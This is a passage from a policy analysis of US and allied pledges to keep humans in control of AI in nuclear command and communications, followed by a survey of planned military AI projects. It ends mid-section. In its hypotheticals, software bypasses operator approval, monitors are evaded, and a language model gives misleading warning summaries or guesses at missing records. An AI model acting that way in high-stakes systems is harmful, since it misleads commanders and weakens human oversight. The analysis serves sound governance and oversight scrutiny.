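In March 2025, Cotton promised Congress that a human would stay in the loop, repeating a sentence from the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The department wrote that, "in all cases", a person would be "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

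The 2021 commission had asked the government to state publicly that only humans can authorize nuclear use. The department promised more than that but did not define the most important words in its pledge.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The sentence ends a paragraph about preventing accidental or unauthorized nuclear use and does not mention AI. The promise therefore applies to a decades-old warning computer as well as to a language model, and an official cannot avoid it by arguing that a program is not really AI.

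"In the loop" is the strict form of human control, so an operator who could only interrupt a program would not satisfy it. The department did not say who the human in the loop would be or what they would have to check.

The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order. It implies that someone other than the President must act earlier, while the information is on its way. If the President were the only human required, the word would add nothing, because the President makes the decision anyway. The rest of the paragraph supports this reading, since the department lists "misinformed" launches, alongside accidental and unauthorized ones, among the things its safeguards should prevent. If a President ordered a strike because of a false warning, the launch would be deliberate and authorized but still misinformed.

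"Executing" covers the steps after the decision. Together with "in all cases", it rules out the automated response that Lowther and McGiffin described in 2019. In that system, the President would have decided beforehand, but no human would be in the loop when the machine carried out the decision.

The pledge covers only "critical" actions, and the department gave no test for which actions are critical. One possible test is whether a mistake in the action could change what the President believes or what the forces do. That would cover a great deal, including software that cleans up a radar signal. A narrower test would treat an action as critical only when one responsible person passes something to the next, as when STRATCOM's commander presents options to the President. That would leave out most of the software that helped prepare the options.

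There is a clue later in the review, where the department lists five "essential" functions of nuclear command:

- detecting an attack, giving warning of it and working out its character
- adapting nuclear plans
- holding the conference at which leaders decide
- receiving and executing the President's orders
- managing and directing the forces.

If "critical" means roughly the same as "essential", the promise covers warning and planning as well as launch. However, the department did not connect the two passages, and an essential function such as warning consists of thousands of small actions that cannot all be critical. Just after the list, the department says it will use "advanced decision support technology" in the next NC3 system, so it evidently thought such software could be compatible with the promise.

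The phrase "initiate and terminate" means the pledge covers stopping a nuclear war as well as starting one. For example, if the President recalled bombers on their way to a target, software could not decide by itself whether to pass on the recall. Read literally, the phrase does not cover decisions in between, such as changing targets during a war. That gap is probably unintended, since each new strike could count as a new initiation.

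### A filter, a ranking and a route

A program might examine the objects reported by satellites and radars and remove those it judges to be false, such as debris or reflected sunlight. An operator can still catch the mistake if the program wrongly keeps an object, but nobody would see a real missile that it wrongly removed.

Each removal is critical under the consequence test and needs a person's approval. If the program removes 10,000 objects a day and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, the checks would take almost 28 hours of work every day, and the filter would save very little. No removal is critical under the handover test, because an operator still reports the remaining objects to the commander. A reasonable compromise would let the program label objects as probably false but require a person's approval before it removes anything resembling a missile from the screen.

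The promise's wording also lets an official argue that it does not apply to the filter. The promise covers information for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and if the filter hides a missile, the President may have no decision to make. This is a poor argument, because a President who hears nothing about a real attack is also misinformed.

The pledge more clearly covers a program that ranks strike options, because its list is meant to inform the President and the order may well affect the choice. If the list went straight to the President's screen, no human would be in the loop while the software informed the President. If a STRATCOM officer had to approve the list first, the United States would be keeping its pledge, even if the officer had 20 seconds and could not tell why the program ranked the first option highest. A process that returned options to the President in "a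 couple of minutes," as Cotton hopes, could meet this standard.

The ranking is harder to judge if the program drops options before the officer sees them. Suppose it generates 40 possible strikes and displays the three it ranks highest. The officer approves those three but has no say over the other 37, one of which might have been the least likely to provoke a wider war. The handover test would not cover those 37, while the consequence test would require someone to review them or at least set the rule for discarding them.

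Suppose the President has given an order and a program chooses the radio path that an enemy is least likely to jam. The program cannot write orders, and the crews check the order's codes before they act. The crews could therefore count as the humans in the loop under the pledge, which would leave the program free to pick any path.

Crews' checks work well against a false order but not against a lost one, because crews cannot check a message that never arrives. If the President orders a halt and the program sends the message over a dead link, the strikes continue. Since the pledge covers decisions to terminate strikes, this failure matters as much as a failed launch order. An operator might not have time to approve every path, but could confirm that each crew had received the message and, if not, resend it by another route.

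### Whether the 2022 sentence still stands

The last four presidents each produced a Nuclear Posture Review during their first years in office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*. A President can change the policy in a review without a vote in Congress, because a review is not a law, and later reviews have reversed earlier ones. In 2022 the Defense Department canceled a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines that it had introduced in the 2018 review.

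The promise has nevertheless outlasted the administration that made it. Cotton repeated it two months after President Trump returned to office, and US diplomats joined Britain and France in renewing a similar promise that October. Together, these statements are better evidence of current policy than the 2022 document alone.

Officials have also used looser language. At a conference in August 2026, Correll emphasized that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media. "Key" is as vague as "critical", and his statement leaves out the actions that inform decisions. The speech does not change government policy, so the stricter promise still applies. But someone who heard only the speech might think that software could prepare information for the President without anyone checking it.

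### The promise with Britain and France

The United States, Britain and France made a joint version of the promise in 2022 and renewed it at the United Nations on October 31, 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement on behalf of all three. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" their own decisions about using nuclear weapons.

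This wording keeps "informing" and the undefined "critical". The earlier wording may have left out decisions made between initiating and terminating nuclear employment, but this version covers them, because changing targets during a war is plainly a decision about nuclear employment. It also replaces "in the loop" with "control and involvement". Control should require more than a quick approval, but the three governments did not explain how it would differ in practice.

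The United States also sought wider support for human control of nuclear decisions by including a clause on it in a draft Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, published in February 2023. The version it launched with other countries that November omitted the clause. Countries that endorsed the final declaration, which is not legally binding, therefore made no promise about nuclear weapons by doing so. Dropping the clause did not cancel the American promise, as the 2025 statement confirms.

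### Biden, Trump and Xi

On November 16, 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had resisted making such a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. In a national security memo the month before, the Biden administration had prohibited the use of AI to get around launch procedures.

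The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than the American pledge of 2022 because it covers human control only over the decision, not over the information behind it or the steps that follow. Unlike the pledge, it leaves room to argue that the Lowther and McGiffin system is allowed, since a President would have made the decision beforehand. That argument is weak, because a President who gave instructions months earlier has little control over what happens on the day.

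The two presidents did not make a formal agreement, so either government could abandon its promise without breaking a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. They negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. A Chinese decision to automate launches would therefore not release the United States from its own promise, which it had made for its own reasons.

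President Trump discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between them on military AI. He said "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

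Bessent's version covers nuclear strikes, since they are major military actions, although he did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks. It also covers conventional operations, which the 2024 statement did not. However, it requires less of the human. He said that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved", and an officer who only watches a screen is involved. He also spoke of "military decisions that SI makes", which could mean that a machine may make the decision as long as a person takes part. He was giving a television interview and does not set nuclear policy, so his exact words may not mean much.

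The Chinese account is even vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It attributes this to Xi alone and does not connect it with military decisions. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions the 2024 statement, which remains more precise about nuclear weapons than the 2026 one.

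There is little sign of a more detailed agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The practical steps came two months earlier, during Xi's visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. None of these commitments mentions nuclear command. If the two sides let their militaries use the incident channel, it could still be useful in a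 nuclear crisis, for example to explain that a faulty program had caused a suspicious military movement.

### Why the United States voted no at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record). The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

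The resolution that the United States voted against goes further than the American pledge, so the vote does not necessarily contradict the pledge. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems as a whole, not just over critical actions. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" that control and, as far as national security allowed, to voluntarily tell other countries how they were carrying them out.

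The three Western governments gave a different reason. They said in the French statement that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and renewed their own promise in the next sentence. Their complaint has some basis, because the Assembly mentioned possible benefits for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent, but none for warning or communications. Still, that omission is a modest reason to reject a resolution whose main demand is close to their own policy. The request to publish how human control works may have been a bigger obstacle, although the three governments did not say so.

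Another explanation is that the Trump administration dislikes any UN role in AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the nuclear vote as consistent with that outlook. The evidence is that American diplomats, in their *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI in general, rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". According to the United Nations record of the meeting, that resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and neither Britain nor France voted against it. Yet both joined the United States in opposing the nuclear text. Hostility to the UN may have influenced the American vote, but it cannot fully explain why the three allies voted together.

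General Assembly resolutions do not legally bind states, even when they use the word "demands". The resolution does require the Assembly to take up AI in nuclear command again by placing it on the provisional agenda for the following session.

The drafters also understated what the United States had promised. They described the "informing and executing" wording as British and French policy, and cited the United States only for its narrower 2024 statement with China.

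### What Congress has put into law

A statute would be harder to undo than a policy document. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, sought a law banning nuclear launches by AI. Lieu also proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress did not enact the ban.

One objection to a law requiring human control was that the military already kept humans in charge. Kasperowicz reported in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* that senior military leaders said they were following this principle. But the only officials the article described in any detail were AI advisers at US Central Command, who were talking about tactical decisions, not nuclear ones. Even if nobody planned to automate a launch, a law could restrain a later government that wanted to.

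Congress included a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. Section 1638 states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. It applies this to how the weapons work, "the validation of communications from command authorities" and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions.

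The policy statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge in one important respect, because it covers carrying out decisions but not informing them. It would not clearly apply to the filter or the ranking program. It gives more guidance on orders, because Congress singled out the task of validating them for protection. A program that decides whether an order is genuine performs that task, while one that only chooses a radio path does not.

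The provision also has little legal force. Its title begins "Sense of Congress", as recorded in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AI legislation database AGORA. Such statements normally express an opinion and create no enforceable duty. The policy statement uses "should" instead of "shall", and attaches no penalty or limit on spending. AGORA's summary uses the word "requires" to describe the section's call for positive human actions, which makes it sound more binding than it is.

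Congress did not mean to discourage AI in general. The provision's title refers to using AI "to support strategic deterrence". Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, reads it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* also claims that the provision ensures human authorization of nuclear use, but a statement of policy cannot ensure that.

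The following year's act, for fiscal 2026, did not obviously add anything. LawAI, a legal research organization, lists five notable AI provisions in it, including a steering committee on the future of AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None is specifically about nuclear command. A list of highlights could omit a short nuclear clause, but it would probably include a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

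In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Republican majority accepted the ban as part of a larger set of AI rules based on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which suggests that the principle is not very controversial.

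Using AI *for* a decision could include asking it for advice. The senators probably meant something narrower, since elsewhere in the draft they largely supported the Pentagon's efforts to expand generative AI and AI agents. They also left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier in a separate bill. Her ban could have affected the planning work that Cotton wanted to speed up, but the committee's version would not affect most of it.

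In July 2026, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress. The House committee had approved a less detailed version of the bill that left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

| Text | What humans must control | Whom it commits | Who can undo it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute the President's decisions | US executive branch, as policy | The President | Cotton repeated it in March 2025 |
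| US–British–French statement, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute decisions on nuclear use | The three governments, politically | Each government for itself | Renewed in October 2025 |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing specifically nuclear | Nobody, on this subject | Does not apply | Earlier nuclear clause dropped |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The US and China, politically | Either government | Absent from both accounts of the 2026 talks |
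| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | Execution of the President's decisions; AI must also not weaken message validation | US government, as stated policy | Congress | Enacted |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | No state, legally | The General Assembly | Adopted over US opposition |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 act | The decision to launch or detonate | The Pentagon, if enacted | Congress | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
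| Correll's remarks, August 2026 | Key decisions | Nobody formally | Correll or a successor | His stated position |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military actions, by Bessent's account | The US and China, politically | Either government | No explanation of how it would work |

### Who would notice a breach

The government could break the broad part of the promise without outsiders knowing. If a program began sending attack assessments to the President's conference without an operator's approval, the change might appear only in secret design documents. A launch by a machine would be obvious, but only after it was too late to stop.

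In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department said it would commission an independent review, ordered by Congress, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems. Reviewers with access to these systems could check where a person has to approve a program's output, but the department did not say they would assess the systems against the pledge.

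Congress is better placed to keep checking because its committees can question commanders in closed session and refuse to fund a system. They could also ask some questions in public. For example, the Senate Armed Services Committee could ask the next STRATCOM nominee in writing which actions the command treats as "critical to informing" the President. The nominee could answer in general terms without revealing how any system works.

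## What AI is planned to do, function by function

The pledge to keep humans in control matters most for software close to the launch decision. Most of the concrete AI projects on the public record are further from that decision and involve maintaining missiles, securing networks and processing sensor data.

This section grades each project by how far it has gone, and the best public guide to that is the kind of document that describes it. An *idea* appears only in a speech or testimony. A *request* means an office has asked companies for information or proposals. A *funded project* has a contract or budget, a *prototype* is a working trial version, and a tool *in use* already does the job. A low grade means only that public evidence is thin, since secret work could be further along.

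### Forecasting faults and searching missile records

At the March 2025 panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using AI for predictive maintenance. According to TWZ, Rose wanted AI to find trends in historical data so that staff could plan upgrades and avoid unexpected interruptions.

A tool of this kind would use, for example, the age, temperature, power use and repair history of every radio at a ground station. It would learn which combinations came before past breakdowns, then list the radios most likely to fail soon. Technicians could then replace a part on a quiet day instead of during a crisis.

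The tool would need many past failures to learn from. A cellphone company has thousands of identical radios, but the military may have only a few of a particular NC3 terminal. With so few examples, the software could miss a fault or lead technicians to take a working radio out of service. Ordinary inspections would catch some of these mistakes. Rose raised the tool in a speech as a possibility, not as a project.

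The Air Force has a more definite plan for its land-based missiles. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it said in a notice published on July 24, 2026, that the Minuteman III program kept key data in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", from local hard drives to shared networks. It wants an AI agent that would give staff near-real-time access to maintenance records, design drawings and other sources through a single interface, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*.

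For example, an engineer might ask which missiles contain a valve from a faulty batch. Without the agent, someone might have to find the valve in a drawing, look up the batch in a supplier's file and search the maintenance logs. The agent would do all three searches and return a list.

It could confuse two similar part numbers or rely on an outdated drawing. If it used a language model, it might also fill a gap in the records with a plausible guess. Engineers could check its answer against the original records only if it showed which ones it had used.

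The need is real because the missiles entered service in 1970, and delays to their replacement, the Sentinel, could keep some of them in silos until 2050. Earlier attempts to centralize the data failed for unspecified reasons. If they failed because records were missing or contradictory, a better interface would not fix the problem.

The agent would have no role in launching or operating the missiles. It would at first handle only unclassified data, though the Air Force might later add secret material. According to GovDash's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, the Air Force was only gathering information, wanted answers by October 8, 2026, and would not respond to companies that asked for a formal solicitation.

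The Pentagon has already awarded $31 million to Air, a company formerly called Govini, for a related project supporting the land-based missile fleet, TechRadar reports. The work will run until June 2029 and covers obsolete Minuteman III parts and purchases for Sentinel, according to ExecutiveBiz. Air's software is meant to identify gaps and risks in the supply chain. The project is only weak evidence of AI in nuclear maintenance, because much of the work consists of joining databases.

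### Watching the networks

The Defense Information Systems Agency manages essential NC3 infrastructure and helps guard it. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2025, Correll said the agency's director leads the Pentagon's cyber defense center, whose work for NC3 includes "sensing and monitoring".

An AI monitor would learn which computers normally exchange data, how much they exchange and when. It would alert an analyst to anything unusual, such as a maintenance computer contacting a message server at night. Machine learning suits this job because nobody can write a rule for every future attack, though ordinary rules would still work well against known ones.

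An intruder who was already inside the network during the learning period might look normal to the software. An intruder could also change the traffic gradually to avoid detection. In a crisis, commanders would hold more conferences, test more links and switch to backups, so legitimate traffic would look strange when analysts had the least time to investigate.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software is allowed to do. If it only alerts an analyst, the false alarm wastes some of the analyst's time. If it disconnects the suspicious link by itself, it might cut off a radar or a missile base, weakening positive control for the sake of negative control.

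Cotton's March 2025 testimony covered a monitoring pilot and a role for AI in NC3 cybersecurity. Seven months later, Correll credited "tremendous strides" in NC3 cybersecurity partly to money from Congress. Scharre and Depp, who think nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon, give cybersecurity as their example of continuing progress. These statements are good evidence that a monitoring project is funded and that the military intends to use AI in it, but they do not establish that AI already monitors NC3 daily.

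### Sorting intelligence

AI for intelligence analysis is already in use across the military. The Pentagon's AI chief estimated that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Scharre and Depp write that US forces recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

These tools take in satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports. One program might mark every aircraft in a photograph of an airfield, and another might compare the count with last week's. A language model could then summarize the change for a commander who has no time to study the pictures.

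Cotton wanted similar help with intelligence products, but he named no tool that STRATCOM was using. Based on his remarks, this was still an idea for nuclear command, though one that needs little new technology. GovCIO Media reports that STRATCOM also relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. That data is one possible route for the "indirect integration" that Cotton wanted researchers to study.

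Agahi uses an example from conventional war to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. On February 28, 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bad intelligence can cause such a strike with or without AI, but software that speeds up targeting leaves people less time to notice that a record is wrong.

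### Knowing which forces are ready

Cotton also wanted AI to help him track the status of his forces. A tool for this would combine maintenance reports, crew schedules, fuel levels and weapons records. A planner might use it to see that one bomber could take off in 20 minutes and another would need a day.

An ordinary database could do most of this if every unit reported in the same format. Machine learning would be more useful for extracting facts from written reports or predicting when a damaged aircraft would return to service.

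The main danger is old information that looks current. A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so headquarters may not know about a recent fault. If the display simply marked the submarine as ready, planners might give it a task it could not carry out. A better display would show when each report arrived.

Combining the reports would also give spies a valuable target. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) concerns an Air Force cloud that combines applications for command and control, logistics and personnel data. An intruder in a similar collection of nuclear readiness reports could learn which missiles were out of service and when bomber crews were short of people.

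The status tool is still an idea, which Cotton described at CSIS in November 2024. The Minuteman III interface could eventually supply some of the data, but the Air Force wants the interface for maintaining the missiles.

### Interpreting missile warnings

In January 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. A track is a series of sensor readings that a computer treats as one moving object. If the computer wrongly joins a reading from a flash of sunlight to one from debris, it may display a missile that does not exist. Agahi explains that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

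A hypersonic glider flies lower than a ballistic missile and can change course, so software trained mainly on ballistic missile data might classify it as a false track.

The public evidence shows only that the software was in development in 2024, and its present state is unclear. Agahi, writing in November 2026, relied on the 2024 report and still treated the software's success as uncertain. Peck reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) that Northrop announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian in July 2026. But that partnership is for air and missile defense, and does not show whether the Space Force adopted the earlier software.

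Agahi also describes two other ways to catch false alarms, presenting them as possible uses rather than projects. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, though a new type of missile might match none of them. It could also look for signs of a broken sensor, which would help because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Agahi cautions that even a correct detection does not establish a threat, since that also depends on the political and military context. A test launch and the start of an attack can look alike at first.

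The most detailed plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. DIU asked companies to submit proposals by September 24, 2026. The software would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. It would separate objects flying close together, identify them and who was responsible for them, and attach a confidence score to each alert.

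DIU wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software would normally process 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but would have to handle bursts of 5 gigabytes a minute, about 200 times as much. The burst requirement is sensible because a large attack would produce a lot of data at once.

The software would show pictures to human operators and send data directly to other machines to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". DIU wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or full automation. Automation might be reasonable for pointing another sensor at an object, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 pledge if the software sent an attack warning to the President's conference.

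DIU does not mention nuclear command in the solicitation, and Peck treats the project as missile defense. But the warning system serves both missile defense and nuclear command. In its questions to Correll, the Senate committee noted that US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the data. STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the overall warning and attack assessment system. If Space Command adopted DIU's software for this work, STRATCOM would have to vouch for warnings produced with the help of another command's AI. Correll promised "comprehensive end-to-end testing" of the warning system, though he was not discussing AI.

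As safeguards, DIU requires the software to show its reasoning, its confidence and the source of its data, and requires companies to give the government documents for evaluating the models and the training data. DIU would favor companies that could use simulated data to test the software against future threats. It expects companies to demonstrate their products in an unclassified environment, which would be a useful early check but would reveal little about how the software performs on classified data from damaged or jammed sensors.

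The DIU plan is a request for a prototype. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a production contract without another competition, so the prototype could become an operational system fairly quickly.

The military already uses other AI tools, such as NORAD's Pathfinder, for related problems. TWZ reports that one use is helping to monitor domestic airspace. Aircraft cross that airspace every day, so operators can compare the software's output with what happened. They cannot routinely check how it would perform in a nuclear attack.

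### Drafting options for the President

A planning tool would start with an objective, such as stopping one enemy missile unit, and limits, such as sparing a nearby city. It would take in intelligence, force status, weather and the expected effects of each weapon. The tool would match weapons to targets, discard plans that broke a limit and rank the rest by speed, expected damage or risk to American crews.

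Rules-based software could do much of the matching. A language model might be more useful before the matching, to turn the President's spoken request into objectives and limits, and afterward, to explain the results. But it could misunderstand the request. "Stop those missiles" might mean destroying the launchers or cutting their communications, which could have very different consequences.

The ranking can reflect only the factors someone has included. For example, a missile from a silo in the northern United States might be the fastest way to hit a target in North Korea, but its path could cross Russia, and Russian officers might think they were under attack. Software that ranked plans by speed and damage would still put that missile first, unless planners had included the flight path as a factor.

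Cotton was the main official to propose faster planning. He said that STRATCOM was already developing AI-enabled decision support tools in October 2024, but his speech does not establish that they included a program for drafting strike options. Correll likewise only suggested wargaming software, in a speech in August 2026.

Work outside nuclear command shows how fast such planning might become. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool that would be faster than the couple of minutes Cotton wanted, and notes continuing concerns about how to govern software agents. Such speed is easier to justify in conventional war, where commanders can often see the result of one strike before ordering another, than in nuclear war, where a President may not get a chance to correct a choice.

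### Choosing a path for the order

Major General Neuman proposed that AI find the "fastest and most secure pathway" from the decision-maker to the forces. The software would treat the network as a map of links through satellites, aircraft, cables and ground radios. For each link, it would estimate the delay and the chance that an enemy had jammed, destroyed or broken into it. It would then compare complete routes and send the message over the best one. Ordinary network software already finds fast routes by following fixed rules, so machine learning would mainly help estimate which links were unsafe.

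The fastest route may not be the most secure. One route might take 5 seconds and have a 90 percent chance of delivering the order, while another might take 40 seconds and have a 99 percent chance. Someone has to decide in advance how much delay to accept for a more reliable route.

The military may do better to send a launch order by every available route than to choose one, since an emergency action message is short enough to allow this. Three routes that each work 90 percent of the time would deliver at least one copy 99.9 percent of the time, if their failures were independent. The choice of route matters more for conference calls and other heavy traffic, or when a transmission might reveal the sender's position.

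An enemy could also try to influence the software's routing, for example by lightly jamming several links so that the software moves traffic onto a link the enemy can cut at the critical moment.

The routing tool would need an accurate picture of the radio spectrum, and Correll wrote in October 2025 that the military could not yet provide a complete one. He blamed limits on information and "institutional stovepipes", and said that STRATCOM's "AI-ready" software was supposed to close some of the gaps. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was also looking into simulations that might improve electronic warfare testing. Both efforts could help a routing tool, but Correll did not connect either with one. Neuman's proposal is still only an idea from a speech, in which he said how he "would envision" AI in communications.

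### Whether nuclear AI is a Pentagon priority

| Function | Main public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Rose's remarks; Minuteman III notice; contract with Air | Idea; request; funded, with AI's share unclear |
| Network defense | Cotton's 2025 testimony; Scharre and Depp | Funded monitoring pilot, with AI intended |
| Intelligence | Croxton on Maven; Cotton's remarks | In use across the military; idea for STRATCOM |
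| Force status | Cotton's remarks at CSIS | Idea |
| Missile warning | Northrop's software; DIU solicitation | In development in 2024; prototype requested |
| Planning options | Speeches by Cotton and Correll | Unnamed decision tools in development, by Cotton's account; wargaming an idea |
| Routing orders | Neuman's remarks | Idea |

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They thought the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Publicly known projects mostly support their assessment. The evidence for uses closest to a launch order comes from speeches, and the AI tools in daily use serve the military as a whole.

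A low priority for the Pentagon may still be a high priority for STRATCOM, whose commander had called AI "integral" to its mission three months earlier. General-purpose AI tools may also reach nuclear command through shared systems. Hays writes that NC3 modernization must align with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the military's effort to connect its sensors and forces. If that network came to depend on AI, NC3 might receive AI output even without a nuclear AI program.

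The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published three days before Scharre and Depp's assessment, was more alarming. It argued that the AI behind recent American operations in Iran was "now coming to the nuclear arsenal". Its main concern was "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy missile before it takes off. The name comes from a timeline on which events before the launch are to the left.

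The New Republic traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defense. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. AI could help by searching satellite images for mobile launchers, comparing their movements with past exercises and estimating which ones are preparing to fire. It might produce a warning, a list of targets or both.

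The software would have to be extremely accurate to make a disarming strike possible. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the software finds each one 95 percent of the time. On average it would miss five, and the chance of finding all 100 would be about 0.6 percent if the errors were independent. But that country's government would not know how well the software worked, so it might still prepare to fire early, as Shanahan fears.

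Success in the Iran war makes better missile tracking more plausible, but it does not show that AI could reliably find Russia's or China's mobile missiles. The New Republic cites the killing of Iranian leaders and the damage to missile production. But factories do not move, and finding individual leaders is a different task from tracking a large nuclear force that is trying to hide.

The two accounts are also less contradictory than they seem, because Scharre and Depp were judging AI in American nuclear operations, while The New Republic was most worried about AI that finds other countries' nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies and conventional forces could use that kind of AI without changing NC3. Scharre and Depp themselves say that planning and intelligence analysis are among the Pentagon's priorities, so missile tracking could advance quickly even if the adoption of AI in NC3 is delayed.

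Scharre and Depp have the stronger case on NC3 itself. The Minuteman III and DIU requests came after they wrote, but the Minuteman III request concerns maintenance records and the DIU request does not mention nuclear command. The DIU project still brings AI closer to nuclear command, because the office wants software to uncover "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss. If its output reached the nuclear warning centers, officers might have to brief the President on a predicted attack before it had begun.

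## Whether the Pentagon's general AI rules reach nuclear command

There is no public rulebook for AI in nuclear command. Cotton said he had issued guidance for STRATCOM but did not say what it allowed. Outsiders therefore have to work out whether the Pentagon's general AI rules, or its older rules for nuclear weapons, would cover the software officials have in mind.

Suppose a language model summarizes warning data for the officers who advise the President. Satellites report three rocket plumes over the northern Pacific, but the radar that would normally confirm them is off for repairs. The model receives both facts among dozens of routine messages and produces this summary: "Three launches detected. No conflicting radar data." Both sentences are true, but an officer with one minute to read them could easily think the radar had confirmed the launches, and might tell the STRATCOM commander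 that confidence in the warning was high. A useful rule would ensure that someone catches this problem, either while testing the tool or while using it.

### The 2020 ethical principles

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles requiring the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains their full text.

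Three of the principles fit the summary tool quite well. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources. An officer who could click on the second sentence to see the radar reports behind it would find none. "Reliable" means that the AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests it within those uses throughout its service life. Passing tests on summarizing news reports would not qualify a model to summarize missile warnings. "Governable" means that staff can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off. That would help less here, because the tool seems to be working normally.

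The Pentagon's AI principles apply to its AI generally, so they cover advisory software as well as weapons. But they are loosely worded. Staff must have an "appropriate" understanding and use "appropriate" judgment, and the principles don't specify an official who must approve a tool before anyone uses it. A program manager could satisfy them with either a thorough audit or a brief training course.

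The Pentagon's AI ethical principles also bind weapons more firmly than any other use of AI. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. For the summary tool, their authority rests on the 2020 memo, and the department's leaders are now rethinking what "responsible AI" should mean.

### Directive 3000.09 and the line around weapons

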